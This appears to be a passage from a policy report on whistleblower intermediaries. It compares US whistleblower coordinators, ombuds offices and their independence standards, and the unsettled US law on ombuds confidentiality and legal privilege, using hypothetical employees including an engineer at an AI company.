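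The old title was misleading because the office did not work like an ombuds. The statute does not guarantee that conversations with the coordinator stay confidential, so an employee should ask about confidentiality before going into detail. In December 2016 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work, had advised offices that called themselves ombuds but did not meet the profession's standards to consider another name. The House committee gave no reason for the new title, so it is unclear whether this advice prompted the change.

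### One meat inspector, four offices

Suppose a meat inspector at the US Department of Agriculture discovers that her supervisor has been deleting her reports of contaminated equipment. She could start with the department's whistleblower protection coordinator, who would tell her that the Whistleblower Protection Act probably covers her. The act protects most federal civil servants who disclose illegality, waste or corruption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). It also covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health. The inspector general's web page, *Whistleblower Protection Coordinator*, says the coordinator does not act as an advocate for whistleblowers.

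She could then report the deleted records to the inspector general. Under 5 U.S.C. § 407, the inspector general may investigate but does not have to. The office cannot disclose her identity without her consent unless the inspector general decides that disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. The head of the department cannot stop the investigation. But it ends in findings and recommendations, and the department's managers would still have to restore the records and get the equipment cleaned.

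If the supervisor then transferred her to a plant two hours away, she would need the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. It can press the department to reverse the transfer and, if that fails, take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides disputes between federal employees and their agencies. If the Office of Special Counsel closes her case or has not sought a remedy for her within 120 days, she can go to the board herself. The board is the only one of the four offices that can issue a binding order, and it can order the department to return her to her old post. It would rule on the transfer, not on whether the equipment was clean.

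Her options would be narrower if she worked for a contractor. The Office of Special Counsel has no jurisdiction over contractors' employees, even those who work directly for an agency, and tells them to take retaliation complaints to the agency's inspector general. The contractor staff at Hanford were also outside its jurisdiction.

Intelligence agencies do not have to appoint a coordinator. The 2012 Senate report describes the separate procedure their employees can use to bring classified concerns to Congress. The employee tells an inspector general, who sends the information to the head of the agency if it seems credible. The agency head must then forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee may go to the committees directly, after notifying the agency head and following the agency head's security instructions. The report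 notes that this procedure offered no redress to employees who suffered retaliation for using it, and the 2012 bill included new protections to fix that.

### Whether coordinators help

In 2018 the House committee called the ombudsman program "a successful pilot." Its evidence was a February 2017 letter from the council of inspectors general, whose members appoint the ombudsmen, so the praise deserves some skepticism.

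A few years earlier, POGO had checked the websites of all 72 statutory inspectors general for information about the ombudsman. Most gave clear information, and some that did not have to appoint an ombudsman had done so anyway. The inspectors general of the Department of Homeland Security, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the Railroad Retirement Board were required to appoint one but published little or nothing about it. Homeland Security had 240,000 employees, and half the links its inspector general offered on whistleblower rights did not work. USAID's inspector general put up a page within days, and POGO's *Watchdogs Publish More Information on Whistleblower Rights* reported the following week that a few offices were improving.

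POGO's website check was quick and useful, but it shows only whether an employee can find the ombudsman. POGO did not ask whether people who spoke to one were more likely to report, chose a better route or kept their jobs. The House committee's report has no figures on this either. Because the ombudsman's job is to inform people, the obvious test would be to repeat the 2010 survey question and see whether the 55% has risen.

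The meat inspector's coordinator can point her to an investigator whom the department head cannot stop and a board that can reverse her transfer. An AI company could cheaply appoint its own coordinator, but the role would be useful only if employees had comparable rights for the coordinator to explain.

A 2022 amendment also made coordinators responsible for informing employees who have a complaint about the inspector general's own office. Noncriminal allegations against the office's senior staff go to the Integrity Committee of the inspectors general's council. A recent GAO review found that the committee's final reports did not always reflect the conclusions of the office that had helped to investigate, and did not explain the differences in detail. Having inspectors general investigate one another is better than having them investigate themselves, but it leaves a complainant with nobody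 outside the profession to turn to.

### Ombuds offices for industry and for staff

Other federal offices do use the ombuds title in its usual sense. The Department of Commerce opened the first, the Ombudsman for Business, in 1971, according to ACResolution, a dispute resolution magazine. Many of the early offices took complaints from the public or from regulated companies. In 1977 the Smithsonian Institution set up one of the first for its own employees. Such workplace offices handled disputes and grievances, partly because many people found the formal procedures too adversarial.

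A Smithsonian conservator who thinks a workshop's ventilation is unsafe could therefore get informal help settling the problem, which the meat inspector's coordinator does not give. *Human Capital*, a 2001 GAO report, adds that a workplace ombuds can alert management to problems across the organisation, for example when three workshops have the same complaint.

The main study of federal ombuds offices is *A Reappraisal* (Houk, Rowe and colleagues, 2016), which the Administrative Conference published. It combines a survey of ombuds offices across the government with interviews, program documents and case studies. The Conference used the study for its recommendations, *The Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (2016). The Conference concluded that ombuds can spot new or neglected problems, prompt changes in procedure and save money by settling disputes early.

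When describing their achievements, offices that served employees were more likely to report giving people a safe way to discuss unsafe or illegal behaviour, while those that served the public more often reported advocating for individuals. The whistleblower ombuds mostly reported providing information and guidance, which is the job Congress gave them. These are the ombuds' own accounts, and Mary Rowe, one of the researchers, has spent much of her career defending the organizational ombuds model. The study is good evidence of what the offices do, but weaker evidence of how much difference they make.

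The Conference found that most federal ombuds shared three standards: independence, confidentiality and impartiality. It warned that an office that departs from them will find it harder to defend its confidentiality in a legal challenge. It advised agencies to publish the office's budget and to protect the ombuds from retaliation, including removal, for looking into a problem. It also advised that every office have its work evaluated periodically, by outside ombuds professionals if necessary. The Conference said an ombuds may advocate for a fair process after an impartial review, but may advocate for a particular outcome only if the office was set up with that responsibility.

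### An ombuds for congressional offices

The House of Representatives opened its Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds in 2020, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *Two Years Later, House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds Reports Success*. The office serves members of Congress, their staff and House committees, and cannot take disclosures from whistleblowers. It gives whistleblowers who contact it a list of places to go and some general advice.

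People with evidence of wrongdoing often write to their representative, and the letter may go to a junior caseworker in a district office who has never handled one. An untrained caseworker might forward the whole letter, including the writer's name, to the agency accused of the wrongdoing. At the request of a House committee, GAO had already identified practices that Congress could adopt for receiving and referring such information.

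The office teaches staff to run an intake system, identify urgent cases, refer cases to the right body, follow up and protect the source's identity. *Congressional Services* explains that House rules forbid offices to publicly identify someone who has made a protected disclosure to Congress unless that person has first consented in writing. Staff cannot give whistleblowers legal advice, but *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* suggests that staff recommend whistleblowers see a lawyer before handing over restricted documents. In 2025 the office also helped introduce three encrypted ways for whistleblowers to communicate with the House.

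*2025 Annual Report* (Devine, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an office of four people with a budget of $1.25 million a year. In 2025, 592 staff from 276 House offices took its training. The office gave 258 confidential consultations on individual cases, up from 139 in its 2021 report, and 603 on setting up intake procedures, up from 76. It did so despite closing from 1 October to 12 November, when Congress had not passed a budget. Its work also covers whistleblowers from private companies, and it recently published a fact sheet on the technology industry, so it could advise a congressional office that received a letter from an engineer at an AI company.

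Of the 107 people who answered the ombuds office's yearly survey (a 15% response rate), 84% said they had more confidence in working with whistleblowers. Only 8% said their own office had strengthened its intake procedures, although 17% had used the service designed for that. A caseworker may not know or control their office's procedures, but the 8% is still the better measure, because a whistleblower benefits more from a secure procedure than from a confident caseworker. Devine and colleagues do not report what happened to the whistleblowers, and the ombuds office never meets most of them.

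### The removals of 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Phyllis Fong at the Department of Agriculture. A president may remove an inspector general but must tell Congress 30 days beforehand and, since 2022, give detailed reasons specific to the case. Trump did not do this. In September 2025 a federal judge found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule gives Congress time to object but does not protect an inspector general's job.

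In February he also dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Dellinger returned to work under a court order, then dropped his case in March after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. The president also removed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which then had too few members to decide appeals for about six months, until October 2025. Gephart (2020), in *And Now a Word With … OSC's Louis Lopez*, had reported an earlier period when the board had no members and more than 2,500 cases waiting, after the Senate failed to act on nominees.

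Suppose the meat inspector's transfer had happened that summer. Her coordinator could have described the same rights as a year earlier, but the inspector general would have been new or acting, and the board could not have decided an appeal of a judge's first ruling by either side. Accurate advice about a remedy is much less useful when nobody can provide that remedy. She might also have wondered whether an acting inspector general would pursue a case that embarrassed the president's appointees.

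The coordinators kept working. Devine and colleagues report that the House ombuds office attended the quarterly meetings of the coordinators' working group in 2025. An employee in 2026 can still consult a coordinator, and the board has been able to decide appeals again since October 2025. But coordinators have no fixed term, and the statute does not protect them from an unsympathetic new boss. The main safeguard is a limit on who can fill in when an inspector general's post is vacant. Under the 2022 amendments, when an inspector general dies, resigns or otherwise cannot serve, the deputy normally takes over, and the president can substitute only someone who already works in an inspector general's office. Slovakia's abandoned law, by contrast, would have let the speaker of parliament choose the interim head. The US wording does not mention dismissal, however, so it is uncertain whether the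 limit applies after removals like those of January 2025.

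## What makes an intermediary independent

An English speak-up guardian is independent of the ward manager but depends on the board that sets the guardian's hours. Calling an office "independent" is therefore not very informative unless readers know who controls it and how. The main questions are who appoints the head of the office, who can remove that person and on what grounds, who sets the budget, to whom the office reports, whether it can publish without permission, whether it can obtain documents, and who can close it. An employee can often find the answers in a law, a charter or a contract before deciding whether to trust the office.

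### What two published standards ask

The American Bar Association's *Standards for the Establishment and Operation of Ombuds Offices* (2004) cover offices in governments, universities and private companies. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, wrote its *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) for states.

| Point | American Bar Association | Venice Commission |
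|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Free of influence from people who might be the subject of a complaint | Public, merit-based selection, preferably with election by a large majority of parliament |
| Removal | Only for good cause, through a fair procedure | Only for incapacity or misconduct, by at least the majority needed for election |
| Budget | Its own allocation, safe from retaliatory cuts | Adequate by law, with the ombudsman proposing a draft; no cuts during the year unless other state institutions face them too |
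| Reporting line | Directly to the legislature, governing body or chief executive | To parliament, at least once a year |
| Publishing | Regular public reports | All reports to parliament made public |
| Documents | All relevant information, except where the law restricts it | A legally enforceable right to everything relevant, including privileged material |
| Closure | Nobody under scrutiny can close the office in retaliation | The state must not suppress the office or obstruct its work |

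The American Bar Association and the Venice Commission differ most on closure. The American Bar Association asks whether anyone the office may examine, or anyone directly responsible for such a person, could close the office, remove its head or cut its budget "for retaliatory purposes". Managers seldom admit to retaliation, so if a company closed its ombuds office during a round of cost cuts, the ombuds would have to prove that the cuts were a pretext. The Venice Commission rules out any action "aiming at or resulting in" suppression of the office, so the ombuds would not have to prove a motive.

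The American Bar Association's most practical advice on securing independence is in a footnote to its standards. An employer could give the ombuds a set term, no other duties, access to an independent lawyer and a contract with significant severance pay for dismissal without good cause. It could also place the office above the heads of the units likely to generate the most complaints. These are examples, so an employer can ignore many of them and still claim to follow the standards. The United States Ombudsman Association opposed the 2001 version partly because it feared that a single text for every kind of office would weaken offices that already had a statute.

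### What a private company can copy

Much of the Venice text assumes a parliament that is separate from the officials under scrutiny. A company's nearest equivalent is its board, but the chief executive often sits on it. A company could have its non-executive directors appoint the ombuds and require a large majority of them to remove one. An older best-practice guide from the International Ombuds Association (IOA) suggests involving committees that represent different parts of the organisation in choosing the ombuds and setting the funding. This would give employees a say in an appointment that management would otherwise make alone.

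The Venice Commission's rule on terms of office transfers easily to AI companies. The Commission prefers a single term of at least seven years, longer than the appointer's own. An ombuds who cannot be reappointed has no reason to please the appointer in the hope of another term.

Some safeguards of independence require legislation. The Venice Principles call for protecting ombudsmen from legal proceedings over what they say and do in office, even after they leave. A company cannot stop an outsider from suing its ombuds, though it can promise to pay the legal costs. The company's lawyers would probably refuse to open privileged files to the ombuds, because sharing legal advice can weaken the company's right to keep it out of court. The American Bar Association reserves its most demanding requirements, such as the power to issue subpoenas, for ombudsmen created by a legislature.

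A company can also rewrite its ombuds office's charter, whereas a government normally needs a legislature's approval to abolish a statutory office. The American Bar Association advises using the strongest instrument available to set up the office. For a company that is probably a contract, because the ombuds could sue over a broken contract but might have no remedy if the board changed a policy.

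### The detention ombudsman

Even a statute may not be enough to keep an intermediary independent. In December 2019 the US Congress created the Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman inside the Department of Homeland Security. The office served detainees, not employees, but its history is a direct test of how well a law can protect such an office. It took complaints about conditions and misconduct in detention centres run by or for two of the department's agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection.

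The U.S. Code's *Ombudsman for immigration detention* was strong on some points. It made the ombudsman independent of the department's agencies, with the power to inspect detention centres unannounced and speak to detainees in confidence. It required the department to set up procedures for handing over records within 60 days of a request, and the two agencies to set up procedures for answering recommendations within 60 days. But the ombudsman reported to the secretary who ran the department, and the section sets no term of office, grounds for removal or minimum budget.

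On 21 March 2025 the department told about 110 staff that it was abolishing their jobs, according to Mother Jones' *Immigrants are dying in ICE detention* (2026). The office had a budget of $28 million that year. The department said it wanted to save money and called its oversight offices "internal adversaries that slow down operations", according to NPR's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026). By the start of 2026, five employees remained.

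Three nonprofit groups had sued over the cuts to this office and two others. According to Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*, a page by lawyers for the groups, a judge declined in May 2025 to halt the dismissals but ordered the department to post notices that the offices were still open. The detention office's own acting deputy ombudsman defended the downsizing to the court as a "realignment". Allison Posner, the office's former head of external relations, told Mother Jones that the department had also stopped the office from publishing its latest annual report. The statute requires a yearly report to Congress but does not mention publication.

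The department confirmed in May 2026 that the office was closing. It told NPR that Congress, not the department, had shut the office down through a lapse in funding for immigration enforcement. NPR pointed out that the law funding most of the department had not ordered the closure.

The department's explanation has some support. A House Appropriations Committee summary of the 2026 homeland security bill lists the detention ombudsman among the items whose funding the bill eliminates. If the final law kept that cut, Congress did withhold the money. But the department had asked for the cut, stating in its budget request that the office "has been eliminated in its entirety". It had also removed nearly all the staff a year earlier, when the office still had money.

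Although all three offices had a statutory basis, the same bill funded only the other two, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*.

Anthony Enriquez, a lawyer for one of the groups that sued, told ABC News (2026) that the law still requires the detention office to exist. In June the president signed an act providing roughly $70 billion for immigration enforcement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Congress Approves Immigration Funding Despite Abuses* (2026). The office does not appear to have reopened.

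### How the offices compare

The scores below follow the American Bar Association's test. "Yes" means that, under the written rules, neither the organisation the office watches nor anyone directly responsible for that organisation controls the point. For publishing and documents, it means that the office can act without their permission.

| Office | Appointment | Removal | Budget | Reporting line | Publishing | Documents | Closure |
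|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational ombuds | No | Varies | Partly | Partly | Varies | Partly | No |
| Speak-Up Guardian | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| National Guardian's Office (until June 2026) | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Scotland's whistleblowing officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concerns program at a Hanford contractor | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
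| Little Harbor at Millstone | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblowers' champion | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dutch Whistleblowers Authority | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slovakia's whistleblower office | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| US whistleblower coordinator | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
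| Immigration Detention Ombudsman | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Several entries are open to argument. Two of the organizational ombuds's entries are marked "varies" because each employer writes its own contract and charter. The Dutch Authority depends on the government for appointments and funding, which matters to someone reporting a ministry but hardly to someone reporting a private company. Little Harbor gets "partly" for appointment because the company's choice needed the NRC's approval. A bank's champion gets "partly" for documents because the FCA expects the champion to have enough information for the job, although Barclays' monthly report did not mention Staley's part in the case. The Slovak office gets "partly" for documents because its strongest powers concern retaliation, not the wrongdoing itself.

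The closure column needs the most caution. The detention ombudsman is marked "yes" because only Congress could repeal the office, but the department removed its staff anyway. Slovakia's office is also marked "yes", although parliament voted to abolish it in 2025.

Four of the offices that score "yes" on closure score "no" on appointment, budget or both. Hanford contractors must have a concerns program, large banks must have a champion, and the Department of Homeland Security had to have an ombudsman. Each rule required the office to exist but left its budget and the choice of person largely to the organisation the office was supposed to watch. The organisation can comply with the rule and still have a weak office, by appointing someone unlikely to challenge it or paying for too few hours.

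A perfect score does not guarantee a result, since Scotland's officer still cannot make a health board accept a recommendation.

### What distance costs

An office far from management is harder to silence, but it may know less. The detention ombudsman placed case managers inside detention centres, where people could complain in person instead of posting a form to Washington. Complaints reached 11,384 in the 2024 fiscal year, more than two fifths of the five-year total. They fell sharply after March 2025, and Mother Jones reported that a government official attributed the fall to the case managers' absence. Detainees also said that information on how to complain had disappeared from the centres, so the loss of staff may not be the only cause. Either way, the fall in complaints is not evidence that conditions improved.

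Distance from the organization can also mean less expertise. In Michael Peck's case, a panel with nobody from the division behind the NRC's position would have been more independent, but it might have taken longer to understand the evidence. Outsiders have less informal influence, too. The school that enforced its fire rules after hearing from the Dutch Authority's advisers might have called its lawyers first if it had expected a published finding.

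Most of the seven points don't involve this trade, however. A ward manager will tell an ombuds just as much if the ombuds has a seven-year contract rather than a one-year contract. Protecting the budget, requiring good cause for removal and making closure difficult don't reduce the office's access to people and information either. These protections do reduce the employer's flexibility somewhat and may leave it with a poor ombuds for longer, but a removal clause that covers proven incompetence deals with most of that.

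The reporting line and the power to publish both involve a trade-off between independence and effectiveness. An ombuds who reports to the chief executive can get a rota changed in an afternoon, but is badly placed to handle a complaint about the chief executive. Managers may speak less openly to an ombuds who can publish what they say. The American Bar Association suggests consulting people before issuing a report that criticises them, and including their comments. An office can also publish patterns without describing individual cases.

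An intermediary's staff can work on site without being controlled by the organisation that runs it. The detention ombudsman's case managers worked inside the centres but did not answer to ICE. Little Harbor's team had free access to Millstone and reported to the NRC. Staff in this position can get most of the information insiders have while remaining more independent, though people who spend years on a site may come to see things as its managers do.

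Closeness to the workplace matters more when managers would fix the problem if they understood it, or when the danger is urgent. A missing fire door or a badly planned rota needs someone who knows the building and can reach the right person that day, and Scotland's officer would usually get involved too late to help with either.

An intermediary's distance from company leaders matters more when the concern is about the leaders themselves, when fixing the problem would require money they have already decided not to spend, or when outsiders need to believe the finding. Few employees will believe an internal investigator who clears the chief executive, even if the investigator is right.

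But the person raising a concern often doesn't know which kind it is. The nurse may think her ward manager has planned the night shifts badly, when in fact the board approved the staffing to save money. A sensible arrangement lets a nearby office hear her first and requires it to send the case outside once the evidence points to the board, without asking the board's permission. The nearby office needs protection most at that point, because an adviser who has just reported the directors to a regulator still works for them. So even an office meant to be close to management needs safeguards on removal and budget.

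## Confidentiality and the disputed legal privilege of ombuds offices

Even an ombuds whom no manager can dismiss may have to testify in court. US law on this is unsettled, and an employee who is told that a conversation is confidential may think she has more protection than she does.

### Anonymity, confidentiality, privilege and notice

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a fault in the software agents that several hospitals use to order drugs. In rare conditions the agents could order the wrong doses. Her manager tells her to leave it alone, so she considers going to the company's organizational ombuds.

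If an employee phones an ombuds anonymously, no court can make the ombuds reveal a name the ombuds never learned. But her story may identify her if only a few people know about the problem she reports, and her employer may try to trace her, as the chief executive of Barclays tried to do with whoever wrote an anonymous letter.

If an employee gives her name and the ombuds promises not to pass it on, the conversation is confidential. The promise binds the ombuds and, if the office has a good charter, the company, but it does not bind a judge.

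Suppose a patient then dies of an overdose and the family sues the company. The family's lawyers can send the ombuds a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Confidentiality alone is a weak reason to refuse, so the ombuds needs a privilege, a legal right to keep the conversation out of court.

The family might also argue that the company knew about the fault from the day the engineer visited the ombuds. That argument depends on whether telling the ombuds counts as notice to the employer. The profession holds that it does not if the office follows the standards, a position repeated in the International Ombuds Association's *An Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* (2023). US regulators have been more cautious. In 2020 the Department of Education declined to rule out that telling a university ombuds about sexual harassment could count as notice to the university, and said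 the answer depended on the facts of each office. In elementary and secondary schools, telling any employee counts, even an ombuds.

These protections can work against the public. In the family's lawsuit, a privilege would keep the engineer's conversation with the ombuds out of court, and the rule on notice would stop it from counting as a warning to the company. The family would need other proof of what the company knew, perhaps from questioning her manager.

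### How US federal courts decide on a new privilege

Federal courts start from the principle that the public is entitled to everyone's evidence. Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them make exceptions by interpreting the common law "in the light of reason and experience". To decide whether a relationship deserves an exception, many courts use four conditions associated with the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore:

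1. The people talking believed that nobody would disclose what they said.
2. The relationship cannot work without confidentiality.
3. Society considers the relationship worth fostering.
4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result.

An ombuds can meet the first condition by explaining the rules to every visitor. The second and fourth are harder to meet, because they depend on what people would do without the privilege.

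The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed Ricky Allen in 1991 and then had about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. Allen's family sued and asked for the social worker's notes. Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over, and the trial judge told the jury it could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded the family $545,000. An appeals court ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court agreed, seven to two, that the sessions were privileged.

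The majority reasoned that courts would gain little by refusing the privilege, since patients who feared disclosure would not say the damaging things in the first place. It also cited the fact that all 50 states had passed some form of privilege for psychotherapy as evidence of "reason and experience". It refused to let trial judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence in each case, because patients could not then predict whether their conversations would stay confidential, and an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

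Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, said the psychotherapist privilege would cause "occasional injustice" to people with valid claims. He asked how psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed, and pointed out that people also confide in their mothers, who can be made to testify.

Ombuds offices can use one of the majority's arguments in Jaffee v. Redmond, that much of the evidence a privilege would shield would never exist without it. The majority's argument from state law doesn't help them, because the states have reached no similar consensus on ombuds. Justice Scalia asked in dissent how psychotherapy had thrived before it had a privilege. That question is also awkward for ombuds offices, which have spread without a dependable privilege, but their spread does not show how much visitors hold back.

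### Two lawsuits over the same ombuds

Mary Kientzy was a security officer at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The company dismissed her in August 1988 after a disciplinary committee ruled against her, and she sued for sex discrimination. After the committee's decision, she had gone to Therese Clemente, an ombuds at the company's aircraft subsidiary. Kientzy believed other employees had talked to Clemente about her, including a committee member who had since died, and she wanted to question Clemente under oath.

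In *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (E.D. Missouri, 1991), Magistrate Judge David Noce found that Clemente's office met all four conditions. It had promised confidentiality to every employee, was independent of the personnel department and had refused to give the company its files on Kientzy. He reasoned that without confidentiality the office would be just one more place to air a dispute. Two earlier federal rulings supported him, one protecting a prison ombudsman in 1987 and the other a company ombudsman at United Technologies in 1990, though the judge in the second case limited his ruling to that case.

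Noce thought Kientzy could get what she needed by questioning the surviving committee members about the facts, as long as she did not ask what they had told Clemente. That did not help her get evidence from the member who had died. The approach is also weak in discrimination cases, where the issue is often motive, because a manager may make a contemptuous remark to an ombuds and never repeat it under oath.

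Kientzy also argued that the ombuds was in effect an internal appeal stage. Noce rejected this partly because the office had never gotten a disciplinary committee's decision reversed. That finding supported the privilege, but it also raises the question of how much the office could do for someone in her position.

The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for a region that includes Missouri, later rejected the privilege in *Frank J. Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1997). McDonnell Douglas had laid off Carman, a manager, in October 1992, and he sued for age discrimination. He asked for Clemente's notes about him, several other people and the layoffs in his division. The trial court refused, citing the ombuds privilege, and later ruled for the company. The Eighth Circuit sent the case back and told the trial court to order the company to produce the notes, unless there was some other reason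 to withhold them, and then to reconsider its ruling.

The judges welcomed ombuds offices that settle disputes fairly but said creating a privilege required far more. McDonnell Douglas had offered no evidence that an ombuds resolves disputes better than other informal methods, or that its own ombuds was especially successful. Noce had cited about 4,800 communications with the office since 1985, but the judges said nobody had explained what the number meant.

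They also doubted that a privilege would make employees more open, and this is the strongest part of the opinion. In their view, an employee deciding whether to trust an ombuds worries mainly that the ombuds favours the company and will repeat everything to management. A privilege does not remove that fear, and an ombuds without one can still promise not to tell management what employees say.

But a lawsuit may force an ombuds office to break its promise to keep secrets from management. If a court orders a company to give its ombuds's notes to the other side, the company's lawyers will normally see them too. Someone else's lawsuit would then expose an employee who had spoken in confidence about her manager to her employer.

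The judges also divided employees into those with a good complaint, who have nothing to hide, and those who know their complaint is frivolous. Many visitors are in neither group. The engineer may not know whether the fault is serious, and she may have approved the software herself. Lawyers for a dead patient's family would want to know what she told the ombuds.

The judges conceded that managers would probably tell an ombuds less without a privilege, but they saw no sign that managers confess wrongdoing to an ombuds anyway. That may be true of managers who have broken the law, but it is less convincing for a manager who shares an employee's worry about a hazard and wants to discuss it off the record. The judges also did not mention *Jaffee*, which the Supreme Court had decided a year earlier, or consider its argument that without a privilege much of the evidence would be unlikely to exist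 in the first place.

The International Ombuds Association blames the result on the company, which it says had discontinued the ombuds program and did not defend the privilege vigorously. Neither court had any evidence of what visitors would have kept to themselves without the privilege, which supports that explanation. But a better-prepared company would still have to answer the judges' point about what employees fear.

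### Later rulings, and who owns the secret

Other federal courts have reached the same conclusion as the court in *Carman*. In a 1999 case involving the University of Colorado, the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that federal law does not recognise an ombuds privilege. A federal court in Louisiana also found no such privilege in 2000.

The International Ombuds Association nevertheless sees growing recognition of the privilege. Its most recent example is a 2019 ruling that protected Nebraska's state ombuds office in a case about prisons. Because that is a government office, the ruling is of limited help to an ombuds on a company's payroll. The latest company case the association cites in support dates from 1998.

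The most useful later case for a whistleblower is *Gazzano v. Stanford University*, decided by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in June 2013. Dan Gazzano, a groundskeeper, told Stanford's ombuds that his union's former president was still advising the union despite a conviction for embezzlement. The ombuds declined to take it further, so Gazzano wrote to the US Department of Labor. Stanford dismissed him in January 2012, saying he had used uncouth language. He sued for retaliation and asked for the ombuds's records about him, which Stanford claimed were privileged.

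Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered Stanford to hand over the communications between Gazzano and the ombuds. Stanford had given no specific facts showing why the communications needed to stay confidential, and no legitimate reason to withhold Gazzano's own words. Grewal wrote that if an ombuds privilege existed at all, it would probably belong to the person who sought advice, just as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, not the lawyer.

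Grewal wrongly said that corporate ombuds prosecute and adjudicate violations, which the profession's standards forbid. His point about who owns the privilege does not depend on that mistake, but it conflicts with the position of the International Ombuds Association. The association holds that the privilege belongs to the ombuds on behalf of the whole program, because everyone in the organisation relies on it.

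The difference matters if the AI company dismisses the engineer. She may want the ombuds to confirm that she raised the fault before her dismissal, and under the association's view, the ombuds could refuse even with her consent. A fairer rule would let each visitor permit disclosure of what they said, while the ombuds keeps what others said confidential. Even under that rule, her visit would not prove that the managers who dismissed her knew about her concern.

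### State law and the federal act for agency neutrals

Some state laws protect government ombudsmen directly. In the early 1990s, the Alaska Ombudsman supported a bill to cover municipal ombudsmen, noting that state law already excused the state's own ombudsman from testifying. The Model Shield Law Committee, which represented several ombudsman organisations, drafted a *Model Shield Law for Ombudsman* (1997) that also covered people whom companies formally appoint as impartial complaint handlers. Yet in 2023 the International Ombuds Association reported that no state had a shield law expressly covering organizational ombuds.

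A California appeals court took a different route in 1995, giving limited protection to mediation sessions run by an ombuds, based on the right to privacy in the state constitution. A 2017 ruling made the protection harder to claim by requiring the person who wants secrecy to justify it. The association now warns ombuds in California not to assume that their conversations are protected.

The profession is again seeking legal protection for confidentiality. On 9 February 2026 the American Bar Association adopted *Resolution 503* (2026), which urges every state to pass a model Organizational Ombuds Practices Act. The act would set standards for ombuds programs and make their information confidential, with exceptions. Hill, who works for the ombuds services company MWI, reports that the vote was unanimous.

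A state that passes the act could protect ombuds in its own courts, but federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims, which is why California's rules did not decide the question in *Gazzano*. Many discrimination and retaliation suits involve federal claims, so an employee might have protection in state court but not in federal court. Widespread adoption could eventually change federal law too, because in *Jaffee* the Supreme Court gave weight to agreement among the states.

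Ombuds in federal agencies have a better argument for privilege. The Administrative Dispute Resolution Act of 1996 protects communications with a neutral, someone who "functions specifically to aid the parties in resolving the controversy". The International Ombuds Association's *Guidance for Ombuds Facing Litigation Holds* includes a sample letter in which a federal ombuds cites the act in refusing to be a witness in a discrimination investigation, and claims that protection starts with the first conversation.

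That claim is weaker than it sounds. Congress did not write the act specifically for ombuds, and *The Ombudsmen in Federal Agencies* (2016), a draft study for the Administrative Conference, found no government-wide statute on how agencies should set up or run ombuds offices. A meat inspector who only wants to know whether her worry is reasonable may not yet have a controversy with anyone, so the act may not cover her conversation with an ombuds. The act also lets a court order disclosure to prevent harm to public health or safety, if the harm is serious enough to outweigh the damage to future confidence in the process. It does not cover private companies.

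### Ways to manage without a privilege

Since ombuds cannot count on a privilege, they try to have little to disclose. Many destroy their notes when a case closes. The International Ombuds Association advises them to use email only for scheduling, if at all, and suggests separate calendar and video accounts that the employer does not control. Practice varies. Iowa State University's records schedule, *Ombuds Services*, lists intake sheets, notes and correspondence among the office's case files.

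When a lawsuit begins or looks likely, the organisation issues a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve evidence, and the ombuds must stop destroying anything relevant. Even if the notes are gone, lawyers can question the ombuds under oath about what they remember. An office without notes may also find it hard to recognise that an engineer's account matches one from the previous year.

Another method is to make visitors agree not to call the ombuds as a witness. Under the office's charter, anyone who uses the office accepts this condition, and the ombuds repeats it at the start of every first meeting so that a court can see it was routine. In the 1990 United Technologies case, the judge thought the employee must have known that his conversations would be confidential. But a contract generally binds only the people who made it, and neither the dead patient's family nor a regulator or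 prosecutor agreed to this one. The agreement can also hurt the engineer, who may give up a useful witness before she knows she will need one.

The company must also respect the ombuds's confidentiality. If its lawyers search the ombuds's files to prepare their defence, a judge is unlikely to let them withhold the same files from the employee. The association therefore advises ombuds to warn the company's lawyers before any search begins.

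It also recommends that the ombuds have an outside lawyer, separate from the company's legal team, who can ask the court for a protective order, so that the company can't give up the ombuds's confidentiality when doing so would help its own case. But the lawyer can only argue for a privilege, and in the Eighth Circuit would have to argue against the precedent in *Carman*.

A company could instead pay for an independent lawyer to advise the engineer. Federal courts firmly recognise lawyer-client privilege, and she would control it. The privilege would cover her conversations with the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so she might still have to testify about the fault. The lawyer would owe loyalty to her alone, so could not quietly compare her story with other employees' or act as a neutral party between her and her manager.

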